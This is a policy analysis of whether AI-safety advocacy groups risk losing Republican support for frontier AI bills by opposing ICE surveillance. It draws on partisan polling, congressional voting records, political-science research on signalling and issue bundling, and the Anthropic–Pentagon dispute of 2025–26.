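This practice is also the one most directly connected to advanced AI. Guariglia (2026), of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told a House subcommittee in June that Americans' privacy used to depend partly on how expensive it was to follow anyone. An AI model can now combine purchased and public data cheaply. In his example, it infers that someone belongs to a particular mosque from their web visits, social media activity and phone's location during services.

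### Face scans and licence-plate cameras

No published poll appears to split opinion of ICE's street face scans by party. The nearest questions are in YouGov's *Privacy and Government Surveillance* (2026), a survey of 1,003 adult citizens conducted from 15 to 18 June. On the government monitoring a US citizen's "face in public using facial recognition", 9% said it is always acceptable, 52% said it is acceptable only when the person is under investigation for a crime, and 26% said it is never acceptable.

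By that standard, most people would probably object if agents used Mobile Fortify on a citizen who was only watching an arrest. They might not object if agents scanned someone the agents suspected of being in the country unlawfully. In the same survey, 43% supported banning face recognition by all law enforcement agencies and 35% opposed a ban. Those figures cover the whole public, and support for a ban could be much lower among Republicans.

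These surveys did not cover licence-plate cameras, so the case that Republicans would oppose them rests on argument. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit that informs policymakers about advanced AI, made that case in RealClearWire's *AI Surveillance Should Scare Both Democrats and Republicans* (2026). He criticises ICE, Palantir and Flock by name, but sets immigration policy aside and objects to "Big Government" tracking citizens. He sees a "growing consensus" against such surveillance but cites no poll. The surveys support him on some practices but not others.

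### Monitoring citizens and protesters

Most Republicans oppose surveillance of protesters. In a PRRI survey, 65% of Republicans opposed allowing the government to "collect personal data and build a database of Americans who protest government actions", as did 86% of independents and 93% of Democrats. This is the strongest Republican result for a group worried by events in Minneapolis, because the survey was large and PRRI took it within weeks of the killings.

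Other polls suggest limits to that sympathy. Pew Research Center (2026) found that majorities in both parties accept people recording video of immigration officers, including 66% of Republicans under 50 and 52% of older ones, but most Republicans thought it unacceptable to share the officers' locations. In Change Research's *Public Divides Over ICE Mirror Washington Standoff as DHS Shuts Down*, 72% of Republicans and 97% of Democrats called it unacceptable for ICE to use physical force against peaceful protesters. When some people in a crowd are violent, 93% of Republicans and only 25% of Democrats accept force to control it. A statement about observers and peaceful protesters could therefore lose Republican sympathy if the next confrontation turns violent.

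In a March survey, Data for Progress described a government request for AI to help identify security threats, and companies' objections to analysing Americans' location, browsing and phone records. It then asked whether the government should be able to compel companies to give it "unrestricted access to this technology for use in analyzing citizens' personal data". Republicans disagreed by 52% to 40%, and Democrats by 74% to 23%.

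In the same survey, Republicans supported compelling access for military operations by 55% to 36%, so their resistance to compelling access for analysis of citizens' data was more to the analysis than to the government compelling AI companies in general. In a poll by Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the frontier-risk groups, 76% of Americans similarly opposed forcing companies to hand over unrestricted access for surveillance of citizens (Sharma, 2026). Sharma writes that this consensus "cuts across partisan lines" but gives no figures by party.

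Republicans are also wary of some federal requests for citizens' records. The Justice Department has sued states, some of them Republican-led, for their voter rolls. Declare's *Only 23 Percent of Republicans Support Full DOJ Voter Roll Request* reports a poll of Republican likely voters in Georgia. It found that 23% wanted the state to hand over every voter's full information, 22% opposed the idea altogether, and 47% would cooperate if the state protected private details such as Social Security numbers. The headline makes Republicans sound more hostile than they are, since 70% would share at least some data, most of them with conditions.

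### ICE's budget and existence

Republicans and Democrats disagree most sharply about ICE's budget. Change Research found that 91% of Democrats and 11% of Republicans wanted to reduce it, while 80% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats wanted to increase it. When PRRI asked about extra money for efforts to "arrest, detain, and deport undocumented immigrants", 76% of Republicans and 8% of Democrats favoured it.

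Abolishing ICE has slightly more Republican support than you would expect from these numbers. In an Economist/YouGov poll from 6 to 9 February, 78% of Democrats, 47% of independents and 18% of Republicans supported abolition (YouGov, 2026). Raw Story's *'Record high': Staggering number of Republicans now support abolishing ICE* reported 23% support among Republicans in a later poll in the series. Sampling error could explain much of that rise.

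Support for abolishing ICE also depends on the choices a pollster offers. YouGov's *ICE Policies and Practices* (2026), a January survey of 1,129 adult citizens, found that 42% supported eliminating ICE when asked about that alone, and 48% supported reducing its size and funding. An NBC News poll the next month offered several possible changes, of which abolition went furthest. Nearly three in four adults wanted some change, but only 29% would abolish the agency, according to MPR News' *Poll* (2026). Many people who say yes to abolition may mainly be expressing disapproval of ICE.

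Republicans are much more willing to criticise ICE's conduct than to weaken the agency. PRRI found that 74% wanted officers held accountable for unnecessary violence or civil rights violations. Only 30% agreed that officers should be barred from hiding their identity with masks or unmarked vehicles, and 54% favoured letting ICE "regularly conduct surveillance and arrests" at places such as schools, hospitals and churches. Republicans seem to accept accountability in principle but reject most of the specific limits critics propose.

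### "Americans" and "immigrants"

The clearest comparison of wording comes from YouGov's June survey, which asked whether the government may monitor the online activity of various groups.

| Group | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| "Illegal immigrants" | 56% | 27% |
| "People who attend protests" | 34% | 51% |
| "Legal immigrants" | 28% | 57% |
| "U.S. citizens" | 24% | 60% |

Acceptance of monitoring was only four points higher for legal immigrants than for citizens, but it was twice as high for illegal immigrants. The public may therefore be more sympathetic to a group that objects to ICE receiving lawful visa holders' Medicaid records than to one that objects to ICE receiving the addresses of people without legal status. These figures cover all adults, so they don't show whether Republicans make the same distinction.

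Support for data sharing also depends on which agency is named. When YouGov asked how often technology companies should share customers' data on request, 35% said always or usually for the FBI and 27% for ICE. The share who said never was 16% for the FBI and 31% for ICE. When a group opposes data sharing, naming ICE helps it with the general public but could have the opposite effect among Republicans, most of whom view ICE officers favourably.

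Support for surveillance can also depend on its stated purpose. Pew Research Center (2026) found in January that 56% of adults favoured requiring people who want to enter the country to let officers review their social media accounts. In YouGov's spring 2025 survey, only 22% supported checking travellers' devices and accounts to keep out critics of the Trump administration. The questions differ in other ways, but most people probably objected to punishing political opinion.

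Republicans accept some uses of Americans' data. In the RMG poll, voters chose whether to describe data-sharing agreements between federal agencies in general as important tools for solving problems or as privacy violations to avoid. Republicans chose the first description by 63% to 23%, and Democrats chose the second by almost the same margin. The choice, as Napolitan News Service describes it, did not concern immigrants. Republicans object more to a database of protesters than to agencies exchanging records, so a group cannot expect to win them over simply by replacing "immigrants" with "Americans".

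General concern about privacy is an even weaker guide, because someone can have it and still want the IRS to help ICE. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights nonprofit, found that 74% of adults were concerned about the privacy and security of personal data held by government agencies, and said the concern crossed party lines, according to MeriTalk.

These polls differ in date, sample and subject, and none randomly assigned Republicans to versions of a question that differed by one word. The contrast between the polls suggests that wording matters, but it does not measure how much wording alone would change the answers.

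### How Republicans voted in Congress

House Republicans have backed limits on surveillance of Americans' messages and data more often than Democrats have. Section 702 of FISA lets intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a warrant. This also collects messages from Americans who communicate with them, and the FBI can search the collected messages for a particular American.

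In April 2024, Andy Biggs, a conservative Republican from Arizona, proposed an amendment to require a warrant for most of those searches. It failed on a 212–212 tie. Republicans voted for it 128 to 86, while Democrats voted against it 126 to 84. The progressive Democrat Pramila Jayapal was one of its leading supporters, so members on the right and left of the House were voting together against much of the centre.

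Days later, the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act by 219 to 199. The bill would stop the government from buying digital data that it would otherwise need a warrant to collect. Republicans again supplied more of the yes votes than Democrats. Although the bill does not single out ICE, it would restrict ICE's purchases of data such as phone locations. ICE could still buy most of the court and property records it buys now, because officers don't need a warrant for those.

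The Biden administration opposed both measures, so Republicans could vote for privacy and against a Democratic administration at the same time. The same votes would now limit Trump's agencies. Republicans may also worry less about government power when their own party holds it. PRRI found that the share of Republicans who thought the right to criticise the government without fear seemed less protected fell from 54% in September 2025 to 41% in February 2026, while the share among Democrats rose.

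Section 702 came up for renewal again in the spring of 2026. Data for Progress asked about the data-broker limit because some members of Congress tried to attach it to the renewal. The limit had still not become law in June, when Guariglia urged Congress to enact it. Pushing for limits during the 2026 renewal is better evidence of a Republican's conviction than voting for them in 2024, because in 2026 the limits would have restrained a Republican administration.

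### Republicans who might support both causes

Two congressional efforts aimed at ICE by name in early 2026 began with only Democratic backers. In February, Senators Ed Markey, Jeff Merkley and Ron Wyden, with Jayapal in the House, introduced the ICE Out of Our Faces Act to ban face recognition by ICE and Customs and Border Protection. The month before, almost a dozen Democratic senators led by Wyden pressed the IRS for details of its data sharing with immigration officials, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Democrats Pressure IRS for More Info on ICE Taxpayer Requests* (2026).

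Republican John Kennedy has worked with Merkley on the Traveler Privacy Protection Act, which would restrict face recognition at airports by another part of DHS, the Transportation Security Administration. The bill would protect airline passengers, a group that includes most legislators and many of their voters. The contrast suggests that Republicans object less to limits on face recognition, or even on DHS, than to limits on immigration enforcement.

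Kennedy is also one of the 18 Republicans in Congress who look persuadable on frontier AI. So is Rand Paul, who has sponsored the Senate version of the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act with Wyden. The two causes therefore overlap on at least two of the 18, both senators.

It may be larger in the House. Of the 12 persuadable representatives, all but Pat Harrigan and Mike Kennedy were already members in April 2024. Their party gave the warrant amendment 60% support, so if the other ten voted in the same proportion, about six of them supported it. Members interested in AI may differ from their colleagues, so a group should look up each one's vote before a meeting.

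Paul favours strong limits on surveillance because he distrusts government power, and he may well oppose federal duties on AI developers for the same reason. His agreement on data brokers would not by itself win his vote for a frontier AI bill. Support for limits on data brokers doesn't imply opposition to ICE either, and none of the 18 cosponsored the ICE face-recognition bill when Democrats introduced it.

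### The positions ranked by partisan distance

The distance between the parties doesn't by itself show how moderate a position is. It is 60 points for abolishing ICE and 80 for cutting its budget, mainly because fewer Democrats support abolition. The distance on sharing tax records is shorter than on abolition, but the share of Republicans who agree is also lower. A group that opposes only the IRS transfers may consider itself cautious, but only about one in ten Republicans agreed with that position in the 2025 polls.

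Requiring transparency about how the government uses AI in its decisions is one position without a party split, and it probably belongs near the top. In YouGov's June survey, 81% supported it and only about 7% opposed it. Even if every opponent were a Republican, less than a third of the Republicans in the sample would oppose it.

The table lists the smallest distance first. The polls used different questions and samples, so differences of a few points mean little. The figures for health records measure concern, not opposition.

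| Position | Poll | Democrats who agree | Republicans who agree | Distance in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict purchases of personal data when renewing FISA, or let FISA lapse | Data for Progress, March 2026 | 80% | 67% | 13 |
| Do not compel AI companies to help analyse citizens' data | Data for Progress, March 2026 | 74% | 52% | 22 |
| Do not build a database of Americans who protest | PRRI, February 2026 | 93% | 65% | 28 |
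| Do not use IRS records to find people in the country illegally | Napolitan News Service and YouGov, spring 2025 | 52–64% | 8–12% | 40–56 |
| Abolish ICE | YouGov, February 2026 | 78% | 18% | 60 |
| Concern about sharing patients' immigration status with ICE or CBP | KFF, February–March 2026 | 86% | 24% | 62 |
| Reduce ICE's budget | Change Research, 2026 | 91% | 11% | 80 |
| Stop ICE's face scans in the street | No party split | – | – | Unranked |
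| Limit ICE's access to licence-plate cameras | Not a subject of these surveys | – | – | Unranked |

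## Estimate how much a position costs with Republican legislators

A position on ICE surveillance, even an unpopular one, hurts a group with Republican legislators only if it changes what one of them does about a frontier AI bill. Four things have to happen before a statement about ICE can have that effect.

1. *Someone in the office notices the statement.* This is likely if the group sends it to Congress or if an opponent of the AI bill passes it around. It is unlikely if the statement is one social media post among thousands.
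2. *The legislator or an aide infers the group's side.* They have to take the statement as a sign that the group belongs with the Democrats. It can only change their minds if they did not think so already, and if few Republicans take the same position.
3. *The group becomes a worse partner.* The legislator may trust its technical advice less, which matters only if the office was relying on that advice. Or the legislator may fear an attack from a primary opponent, a party leader or the White House for working with the group. That fear can arise even in a legislator who trusts the group as much as before.
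4. *The legislator withdraws support from the bill.* The legislator's other reasons for supporting the bill have to be too weak to outweigh the problem.

The chances multiply, so if each step had an even chance of following from the one before, the group would lose one in 16 of the persuadable Republicans over a statement. Those even chances are invented, but they show how a statement could annoy many Republicans and lose few votes. A group should assume that an opponent of the bill will send the statement to Republican offices with a warning, which would raise the odds by making legislators more likely to notice it and to be afraid.

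Research covers these steps one or two at a time, and most of it deals with voters or interest groups rather than legislators.

### The argument against a second cause

*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, an essay on LessWrong, an online forum popular with people who worry about AI risk, argues that safety groups should say nothing on subjects like ICE. It gives the example of an astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth in 2035. She testifies before Congress and founds an institute to deflect it, but she also posts constantly about zoning reform. People would start to wonder whether the threat was real.

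The essay accepts that AI safety is political. It calls licensing, treaties and the regulation of computing power "load-bearing" politics, because the movement exists to win them. It calls all other politics, including immigration, "hobby politics". It argues that each comment on hobby politics uses up some of the credibility the whole movement shares with people who do not yet agree. One group's statement on ICE could therefore make another group lose its Republican co-sponsor.

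The argument about sincerity is that people doubt someone believes in a catastrophe if she has time for other causes. It would apply to any second cause, even a popular one. The separate argument about partisanship relies on an analogy with climate change.

Climate change divided the parties even though campaigners had a message with universal appeal, about saving the planet for our children. According to the essay, this was mainly because industries that stood to lose from carbon taxes and drilling limits spent decades making climate look like a left-wing cause, and because the proposed solutions resembled what the left already wanted. Activists then weighed in on many other causes, which confirmed to sceptical but persuadable Republicans that climate was part of "a package I dislike". The essay concludes that bipartisanship is unstable and takes constant work to maintain. It recommends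 that safety organisations take no institutional positions outside AI, that people in public roles keep their other causes private, and that the movement cultivate champions in both parties.

The climate analogy only weakly supports the advice to stay silent about ICE. By the essay's account, industry opposition and the kind of solution proposed caused much of the polarisation, so a climate movement that never mentioned another subject might have polarised the country anyway. Frontier AI bills also put duties on rich companies and resemble what the left already wants, and silence about ICE would change neither. The best reply is that a group can at least control what it talks about, even though it cannot choose its opponents.

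Some LessWrong commenters disagreed with the essay's view of the parties. One said the left already wanted to restrict AI, and that safety-minded people had made a mistake by avoiding it, because many of them went to work for AI companies instead. The essayist replied that much of the left thinks AI is a scam, and named Josh Hawley, Marsha Blackburn, Marjorie Taylor Greene and Ron DeSantis as Republicans who worry about it. The essayist also expected Republicans to hold power until at least 2028. Democrats have since won Congress, but bills still need Republican support because of the veto and the filibuster.

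The same commenter said that the most likely way for AI to kill everyone is by first creating an extreme imbalance of power between people, such as a dictatorship, and that the movement worries too little about this. If so, government surveillance with AI is part of the main problem, and the essay was wrong to class it with the hobbies. A group that believes this can follow the essay's rule and still speak about some of ICE's tools, although a Republican legislator might not accept the distinction.

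In another reply, a commenter tested the sincerity argument on two activists. The commenter thought Greta Thunberg seemed to have dropped climate change for other causes, but never doubted that Richard Stallman, the free-software campaigner, took climate change seriously, even though he posts about dozens of subjects. The author replied that every unrelated subject drives some people away for no benefit, and that Stallman had often damaged his own causes. Stallman's example suggests that taking up a second cause doesn't always make people doubt an activist's sincerity about the first. But the commenter was sympathetic, and a sceptical Republican might react differently.

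Another commenter called the climate story too simple, pointing out that almost half the prospective voters of Reform UK, a right-wing British party, favour climate action. The commenter thought AI safety was more likely to split nationalists from internationalists. Neither the essay nor the replies measure how much support anyone has lost by taking up a second cause.

### How a position reveals a group's side

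*Polarizing Pluralism* (Crosson, Furnas and Lorenz, 2021) argues that legislators look for signals of what an interest group really wants because they cannot see it directly. They learn little about a group's party loyalties from its positions on its own subject, since they expect it to lobby on that subject. They learn more when it takes a party's side on something else. That party finds the signal convincing because it hurts the group's relations with the other party, whose members conclude that the group probably does not share their interests and become less willing to meet it.

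To test the theory, the researchers compared groups' public positions on bills under Presidents Clinton, Bush and Obama. They could score 171 groups in all three periods. As the theory predicts, groups took positions on a wider range of subjects over time and divided more neatly into left and right. But the researchers describe their tests as "more descriptive than inferential", and they did not observe legislators refusing meetings.

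An earlier study, *Polarized Pluralism* (Crosson, Furnas and Lorenz 2020), measured how much an observer can learn from a group's positions. It placed more than 2,600 interest groups and 950 members of Congress on one left–right scale by combining the groups' positions on bills with the members' votes on the same bills. Jesse Crosson later told Grossmann (2025), in the interview *Counterproductive interest group polarization*, that a single scale classified the groups' positions even better than it classified the members' votes.

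The mathematics shows why some positions reveal more than others. In the model from the 2021 paper, the chance that a group or legislator *i* supports bill *j* rises with

β<sub>j</sub>θ<sub>i</sub> − α<sub>j</sub>

Here θ<sub>i</sub> is the group's place on the left–right scale, α<sub>j</sub> is how hard the bill is for anyone to support, and β<sub>j</sub> is how sharply the bill separates left from right. A single position is strong evidence about θ<sub>i</sub> if β<sub>j</sub> is large, but almost no evidence if β<sub>j</sub> is near zero, because then both sides are about equally likely to support the bill.

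A bill to cut ICE's budget would split the parties sharply, so supporting it would mark a group as left-wing. A group would reveal little about its politics by supporting the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, the data-broker bill that drew votes from both parties. But legislators don't run this model, and an aide who sees only a headline with "ICE" in it may not notice which bill the group supported. Many frontier-risk groups also have few public positions outside AI, so one statement could make up much of what a Republican office knows about their politics.

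How much a position hurts a group also depends on what legislators thought of the group before. Crosson told Grossmann that groups face the most pressure to pick a side when a party has made the group's main issue part of its brand. Environmental groups have little room to work with Republicans, while transport groups have more. Frontier AI is still closer to transport, since the FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act have Republican sponsors. An AI safety group therefore has more freedom to work with both parties, but also more to lose. Republicans learn nothing new about an environmental group when it condemns ICE, but some have not yet decided which side an AI safety group is on and could take the same statement as evidence that it sides with Democrats.

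Crosson has heard of party leaders warning friendly groups to stop working with the other side if they want action on their own issue. He has also heard of groups hiding cross-party partnerships from their members. These are anecdotes, and he says such threats are hard to test at scale. Still, the anecdotes illustrate the fear in the third step, which a group's good reputation for technical advice would not remove.

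Republicans may be more used to working with left-leaning groups than all this implies. According to its publisher's description, Meli's *Mobilized*, due in March 2027, finds that most interest groups are bipartisan and that many with a clear affinity for one party still choose to work with both.

### Whether distrust spreads to technical advice

The clearest experiment on what happens when a trusted expert body enters party politics examined the journal *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden in the 2020 presidential election. Floyd Jiuyun Zhang surveyed about 4,260 Trump and Biden supporters in July and August 2021. Reason (2023) reports that he randomly assigned some to read a summary of the endorsement and the others to read about the journal's new design. He reminded everyone that *Nature* is one of the world's most prominent science publications.

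Trump supporters who read about the endorsement trusted *Nature* much less. They also asked for substantially fewer *Nature* articles on how well vaccines work when Zhang offered them. Biden supporters' trust rose only slightly, and most of the increases were too small to distinguish from chance. Semafor's *Nature discovers its 2020 endorsement of Joe Biden backfired* (2023) reports that the endorsement also did little to change anyone's opinion of the two candidates.

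One journal's choice also lowered Trump supporters' trust in scientists in general. This is the best evidence for the LessWrong essay's claim that groups in a movement share credibility. A frontier-risk group that campaigns against ICE might likewise lower Republicans' trust in groups that have never mentioned ICE.

A statement about ICE would probably do less damage than *Nature*'s endorsement did. Zhang's experiment skipped the first two steps, because he made sure that his subjects noticed the endorsement and it was explicit about which candidate *Nature* preferred. A group that objects to the IRS accepting invalid addresses is not asking anyone to vote against Trump, but a long campaign against his immigration policy in an election year would be much closer to an endorsement.

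Legislators also differ from the voters in the survey. They can check a group's advice with their own staff, companies or other experts, and many have met the group's lobbyists several times. This should protect a group that gives good advice. But a legislator who takes advice from an unpopular group may have to defend it in public, a risk that survey respondents don't face when they ask for an article.

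Staff may not check the advice closely, either. *Lobbying Influence and Agenda Setting in Congress* (2013) proposes that legislators and their aides save effort by judging whether a coalition of interest groups is credible instead of weighing what it says. It describes an experiment on health lobbying with congressional staff in Washington to test this. If aides work this way, a group could not make up for a partisan reputation by writing better briefings about AI audits.

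### What happens when two causes share a package

Two experiments on climate policy tested how people react to issue bundling, and they got different results.

*Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action* (Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2020) reports a survey of 2,476 Americans conducted in June and July 2019. Respondents saw pairs of climate packages and chose one from each pair. The researchers varied the contents at random to estimate how much each element changed the chance that people would pick a package. A job guarantee raised that chance by 12 percentage points, affordable housing by 11 and a $15 minimum wage by 9.

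Republicans were more selective. They were less likely to choose a package with government-run health insurance or free college tuition, but including affordable housing or the minimum wage had no clear effect on their choices. They also preferred packages with sponsors from both parties to packages with only Democratic sponsors, while Democrats had no preference. This source cue effect suggests that Republican sponsors could reassure Republican voters about an AI bill, whatever its supporters think of ICE.

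The experiment's design may make bundling look better than it is, though. Respondents had to choose one package from each pair even if they disliked both, whereas a legislator can vote no.

*Neutral and negative effects of policy bundling on support for decarbonization* (Marshall, Anderson and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,521 adults, half liberal and half conservative, in August and September 2021. It divided them at random into five groups. One group rated their support for four policies for cutting carbon emissions, such as a carbon tax. The other groups rated the same policies with a second policy attached. The survey left out party sponsors so that people would react only to the content.

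The table gives average support on a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 1 (strongly support). It leaves out people who described themselves as only "somewhat" liberal or conservative.

| Carbon policies presented | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| With a social justice policy | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| With economic redistribution | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| With upgrades to roads, bridges and railways | 0.68 | 0.45 |
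| With a pause on new environmental regulations | 0.59 | 0.46 |

The social justice policies, which included a commission to monitor how policies affect women and racial minorities, lowered conservative support without significantly raising liberal support. The pause on regulation lowered liberal support without winning over conservatives. Marshall and colleagues suggest that people may give more weight to the part of a package they dislike than to the part they like.

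People who called themselves "somewhat conservative" probably resemble persuadable Republicans more than the committed conservatives in the table do. Their support fell by 0.09 when the researchers added a social justice policy. On the four-answer scale, that is equivalent to about 27 in every 100 people moving down one answer, for example from "slightly support" to "slightly oppose". Their support also fell by 0.07 when the researchers added the pause on regulation, which conservatives usually like. A group that puts ICE limits in a package therefore probably cannot offset the lost support by adding something for conservatives.

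In both studies, the choice of second policy mattered a great deal. Neither tested immigration, but the partisan gaps in the polls offer a rough guide. Limits on buying data from brokers have support from both parties, as road repairs do, so adding them to an AI package might lose it little Republican support. Cuts to ICE's budget divide the parties far more and would probably repel Republicans at least as much as the social justice policies did.

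Unlike survey respondents, legislators sometimes accept a bundle with parts they dislike because it is in a must-pass bill. Republicans face no such pressure to pass a standalone frontier AI bill, and adding ICE limits would give them an easy explanation for voting no.

### What a broad coalition can win back

Partners from other causes can also help a bill. In LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*, Geoffrey Lorenz summarises his study of more than 4,700 bills from 2005 to 2014, which compared the groups for and against each bill with what congressional committees did. Committees were more likely to take up a bill when its supporters came from many different industries and causes. Larger coalitions did slightly worse, other things being equal, and groups' campaign donations made almost no difference.

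Lorenz thinks this is because committee chairs have little time and want to spend it on bills that can pass. They can take a varied coalition as a sign that legislators from many kinds of district will have a reason to support a bill. He found a stronger link under divided government, when a bill has to satisfy more people. The US will have divided government again from January, with Democratic committee chairs and a Republican president.

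On this evidence, a civil-liberties partner could help an AI bill get through committee, as long as its business and religious supporters stay. If a position on ICE brings in the ACLU but drives out a group of evangelical pastors, the coalition may be no more varied than before. The result is also a correlation, and groups may prefer to join bills that already look likely to succeed, which would make varied coalitions seem more effective than they are.

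Committee attention also differs from a floor vote. Most bills die in committee, so getting one through is a real achievement, but a Democratic chair can take up an AI bill without Republican help. The group's shortage of Republican supporters matters later, when it needs 60 votes in the Senate.

Crosson, who has worked with Lorenz on several of these studies, thinks legislators learn less from a coalition's variety than they once did. He told Grossmann that so many groups now take positions outside their own subjects that a coalition can cover many causes and still consist of "the usual suspects" from one party. Groups find it harder to build coalitions across party lines, but he finds that those coalitions work as well as ever and may work better, because legislators know they are rare. Grossmann pointed out that politicians from opposite sides sometimes seek each other out for this reason.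 An AI safety group with a progressive reputation could therefore still be useful to a Republican sponsor if a well-known conservative group joined its coalition.

Federal agencies may care less than legislators about whether a coalition is bipartisan. *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Dwidar, 2021) analysed the comments that coalitions submitted on nearly 350 proposed agency rules between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favoured advice from coalitions with many kinds of organisation, but did not favour bipartisan ones. This is weak evidence about Congress, because agencies do not need 60 senators' votes to finish a rule. It would become relevant if the FRONTIER Act passed and the Commerce Department had to write rules under it.

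### What would count as a Republican defection

A documented case of a Republican withdrawing support for an AI bill because of a group's position on immigration would be better evidence than any of these studies. The record would have to show that the legislator supported the bill, learned of the group's position and withdrew for that reason. Timing alone would not be enough. The defeat of Utah's HB 286 and the dispute over the FRONTIER Act can both be explained without ICE, even if a supporter of either bill had commented on the agency that month.

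Legislators' public explanations can also overstate or understate how much a group's position matters. A legislator who dislikes a group's politics may cite preemption instead, because it sounds more respectable and keeps the relationship polite. Another who had already decided to vote no may blame the group's position on ICE to please Republican voters. A group will learn more from private conversations with Republican staff, especially if, before publishing anything, it asks them what would make the bill harder for their boss to support.

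### A rough estimate for each kind of position

None of the studies gives a percentage for legislators, so the estimates in the table below are judgements based on the studies' results and the partisan gaps in the polls. The estimates apply only to persuadable Republicans.

| What the group does | What a Republican office would probably infer | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Supports limits on government purchases from data brokers | Little about its party, since many Republicans agree | Close to none |
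| Issues one statement against the transfer of tax or Medicaid records to ICE | That the group may lean left, if anyone notices | Small |
| Campaigns for months against ICE data sharing | That the group is part of the opposition to Trump's immigration policy | Moderate |
| Puts limits on ICE and duties on AI developers in one letter or scorecard | That the AI bill belongs to a progressive package | Moderate to large |
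| Campaigns to cut ICE's budget or abolish the agency | That the group opposes Republicans on one of their main issues | Large |

The estimate in the second row is the least certain. So few Republican voters oppose ICE's use of tax records that an office that noticed the statement would have good reason to consider the group left-wing. The cost is small mainly because most offices would probably never see an isolated statement, but an opponent who circulated it could raise the cost to that of a campaign. In the last row, the main protection is that some Republicans want AI safety laws for their own reasons and may find other groups to work with.

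A position would also hurt a group more with some legislators than with others. Rand Paul might be more willing to listen to a group that supports limits on data brokers. John Thune has to protect the whole party and would have more reason to avoid a group that Republican senators see as an opponent. Hawley and John Kennedy would find it awkward to drop AI safety after introducing their own bills on it.

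Even a moderate loss of Republican support could defeat a bill in the Senate, where only six Republicans look open to persuasion. If a campaign against ICE drove away three of them, a bill that needs four Republican votes would fail even if every Democrat voted for it.

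## Estimate how the Trump administration would respond

The Trump administration could punish a group working on frontier AI risks that criticises ICE by opposing the group's bill, shutting it out of policy discussions or investigating it. The closest precedent is the administration's dispute with Anthropic over limits on using Claude for surveillance and weapons. But unlike Anthropic, a nonprofit campaign group usually has no federal contracts to lose.

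### Anthropic's dispute with the government

Trump administration officials were already unhappy with Anthropic in 2025 because it had opposed a proposed federal law to preempt state AI rules. That September, two senior officials complained that the company had also declined requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement agencies. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* that the company refused to make exceptions for tasks such as surveillance of US citizens, and that it limited how the FBI, the Secret Service and ICE could use Claude.

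The officials suspected Anthropic of enforcing its rules selectively for political reasons. They also thought its terms were vague, since the policy did not define "domestic surveillance". OpenAI's policy banned only "unauthorized monitoring", which left room for lawful monitoring by police. Some contractors had few alternatives because Claude was sometimes the only leading model cleared for top-secret work. The officials described growing hostility but mentioned no penalty, and Anthropic still had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million when the next dispute became public five months later.

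In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, accused the company of "fearmongering" to bring about regulation. His complaint was about AI laws, not surveillance.

In the February 2026 dispute, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic asked for two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. According to *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026), a Pentagon spokesman replied that the military had no interest in either and that such surveillance was already illegal. He added that the military would not let any company "dictate the terms" of its decisions. Officials threatened to cancel the contract, label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", or use a Cold War law to gain more power over its products. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused on 26 February.

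The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, allowing six months for the change. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally uses for foreign adversaries. He also said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. *Trump bans AI firm Anthropic from federal agencies* (Majumdar and Camino Gonzalez, 2026) reports that Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help with the phase-out.

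In March the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, and the company challenged each designation in a separate court. Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked one on 26 March and struck it down on 27 August, calling it "illegal and baseless", according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. In late September the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, voted two to one to uphold the other, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

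### How long the damage lasted

Officials kept dealing with Anthropic throughout. The day after the Pentagon completed one of the designations, Emil Michael, the undersecretary who wrote the analysis behind it, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" on contract terms. Mondaq also describes later talks about using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, for sensitive work such as defensive cybersecurity.

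The company was conciliatory too. After its August victory, it said it was focused on "working productively with the government", according to Erkul Dayanc (2026), in *US judge rules Trump administration's blacklisting of Anthropic illegal*. Seven months after Trump said the government would never do business with Anthropic again, the company signed a White House accord on advanced AI with him and five other companies. It signed on 29 September, days after the appeals court ruled against it. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

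The legal damage has lasted longer. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Meanwhile, some federal contractors may have to report where they use Claude on government work and stop using it there if the Pentagon tells them to, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Tussle With Trump Administration Faces Fresh Legal Setback* calls the effect muted because Lin's order remains in force, but it covers only the designation made under the other statute. Outside government, the company was still preparing to go public at a target valuation of $2 trillion.

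Anthropic's relations with the administration probably recovered partly because officials wanted its models. A frontier-risk group has nothing comparable to offer, so if it lost White House access, it might not regain it as quickly.

### Which of Anthropic's actions provoked the administration

The two courts disagree about whether the administration was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. Judge Lin found that this criticism was a "substantial motivating factor". She cited public comments by Trump and Hegseth and an internal memo in which Pentagon officials raised the company's risk level because of its dealings with the press. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* quotes her conclusion that they wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic".

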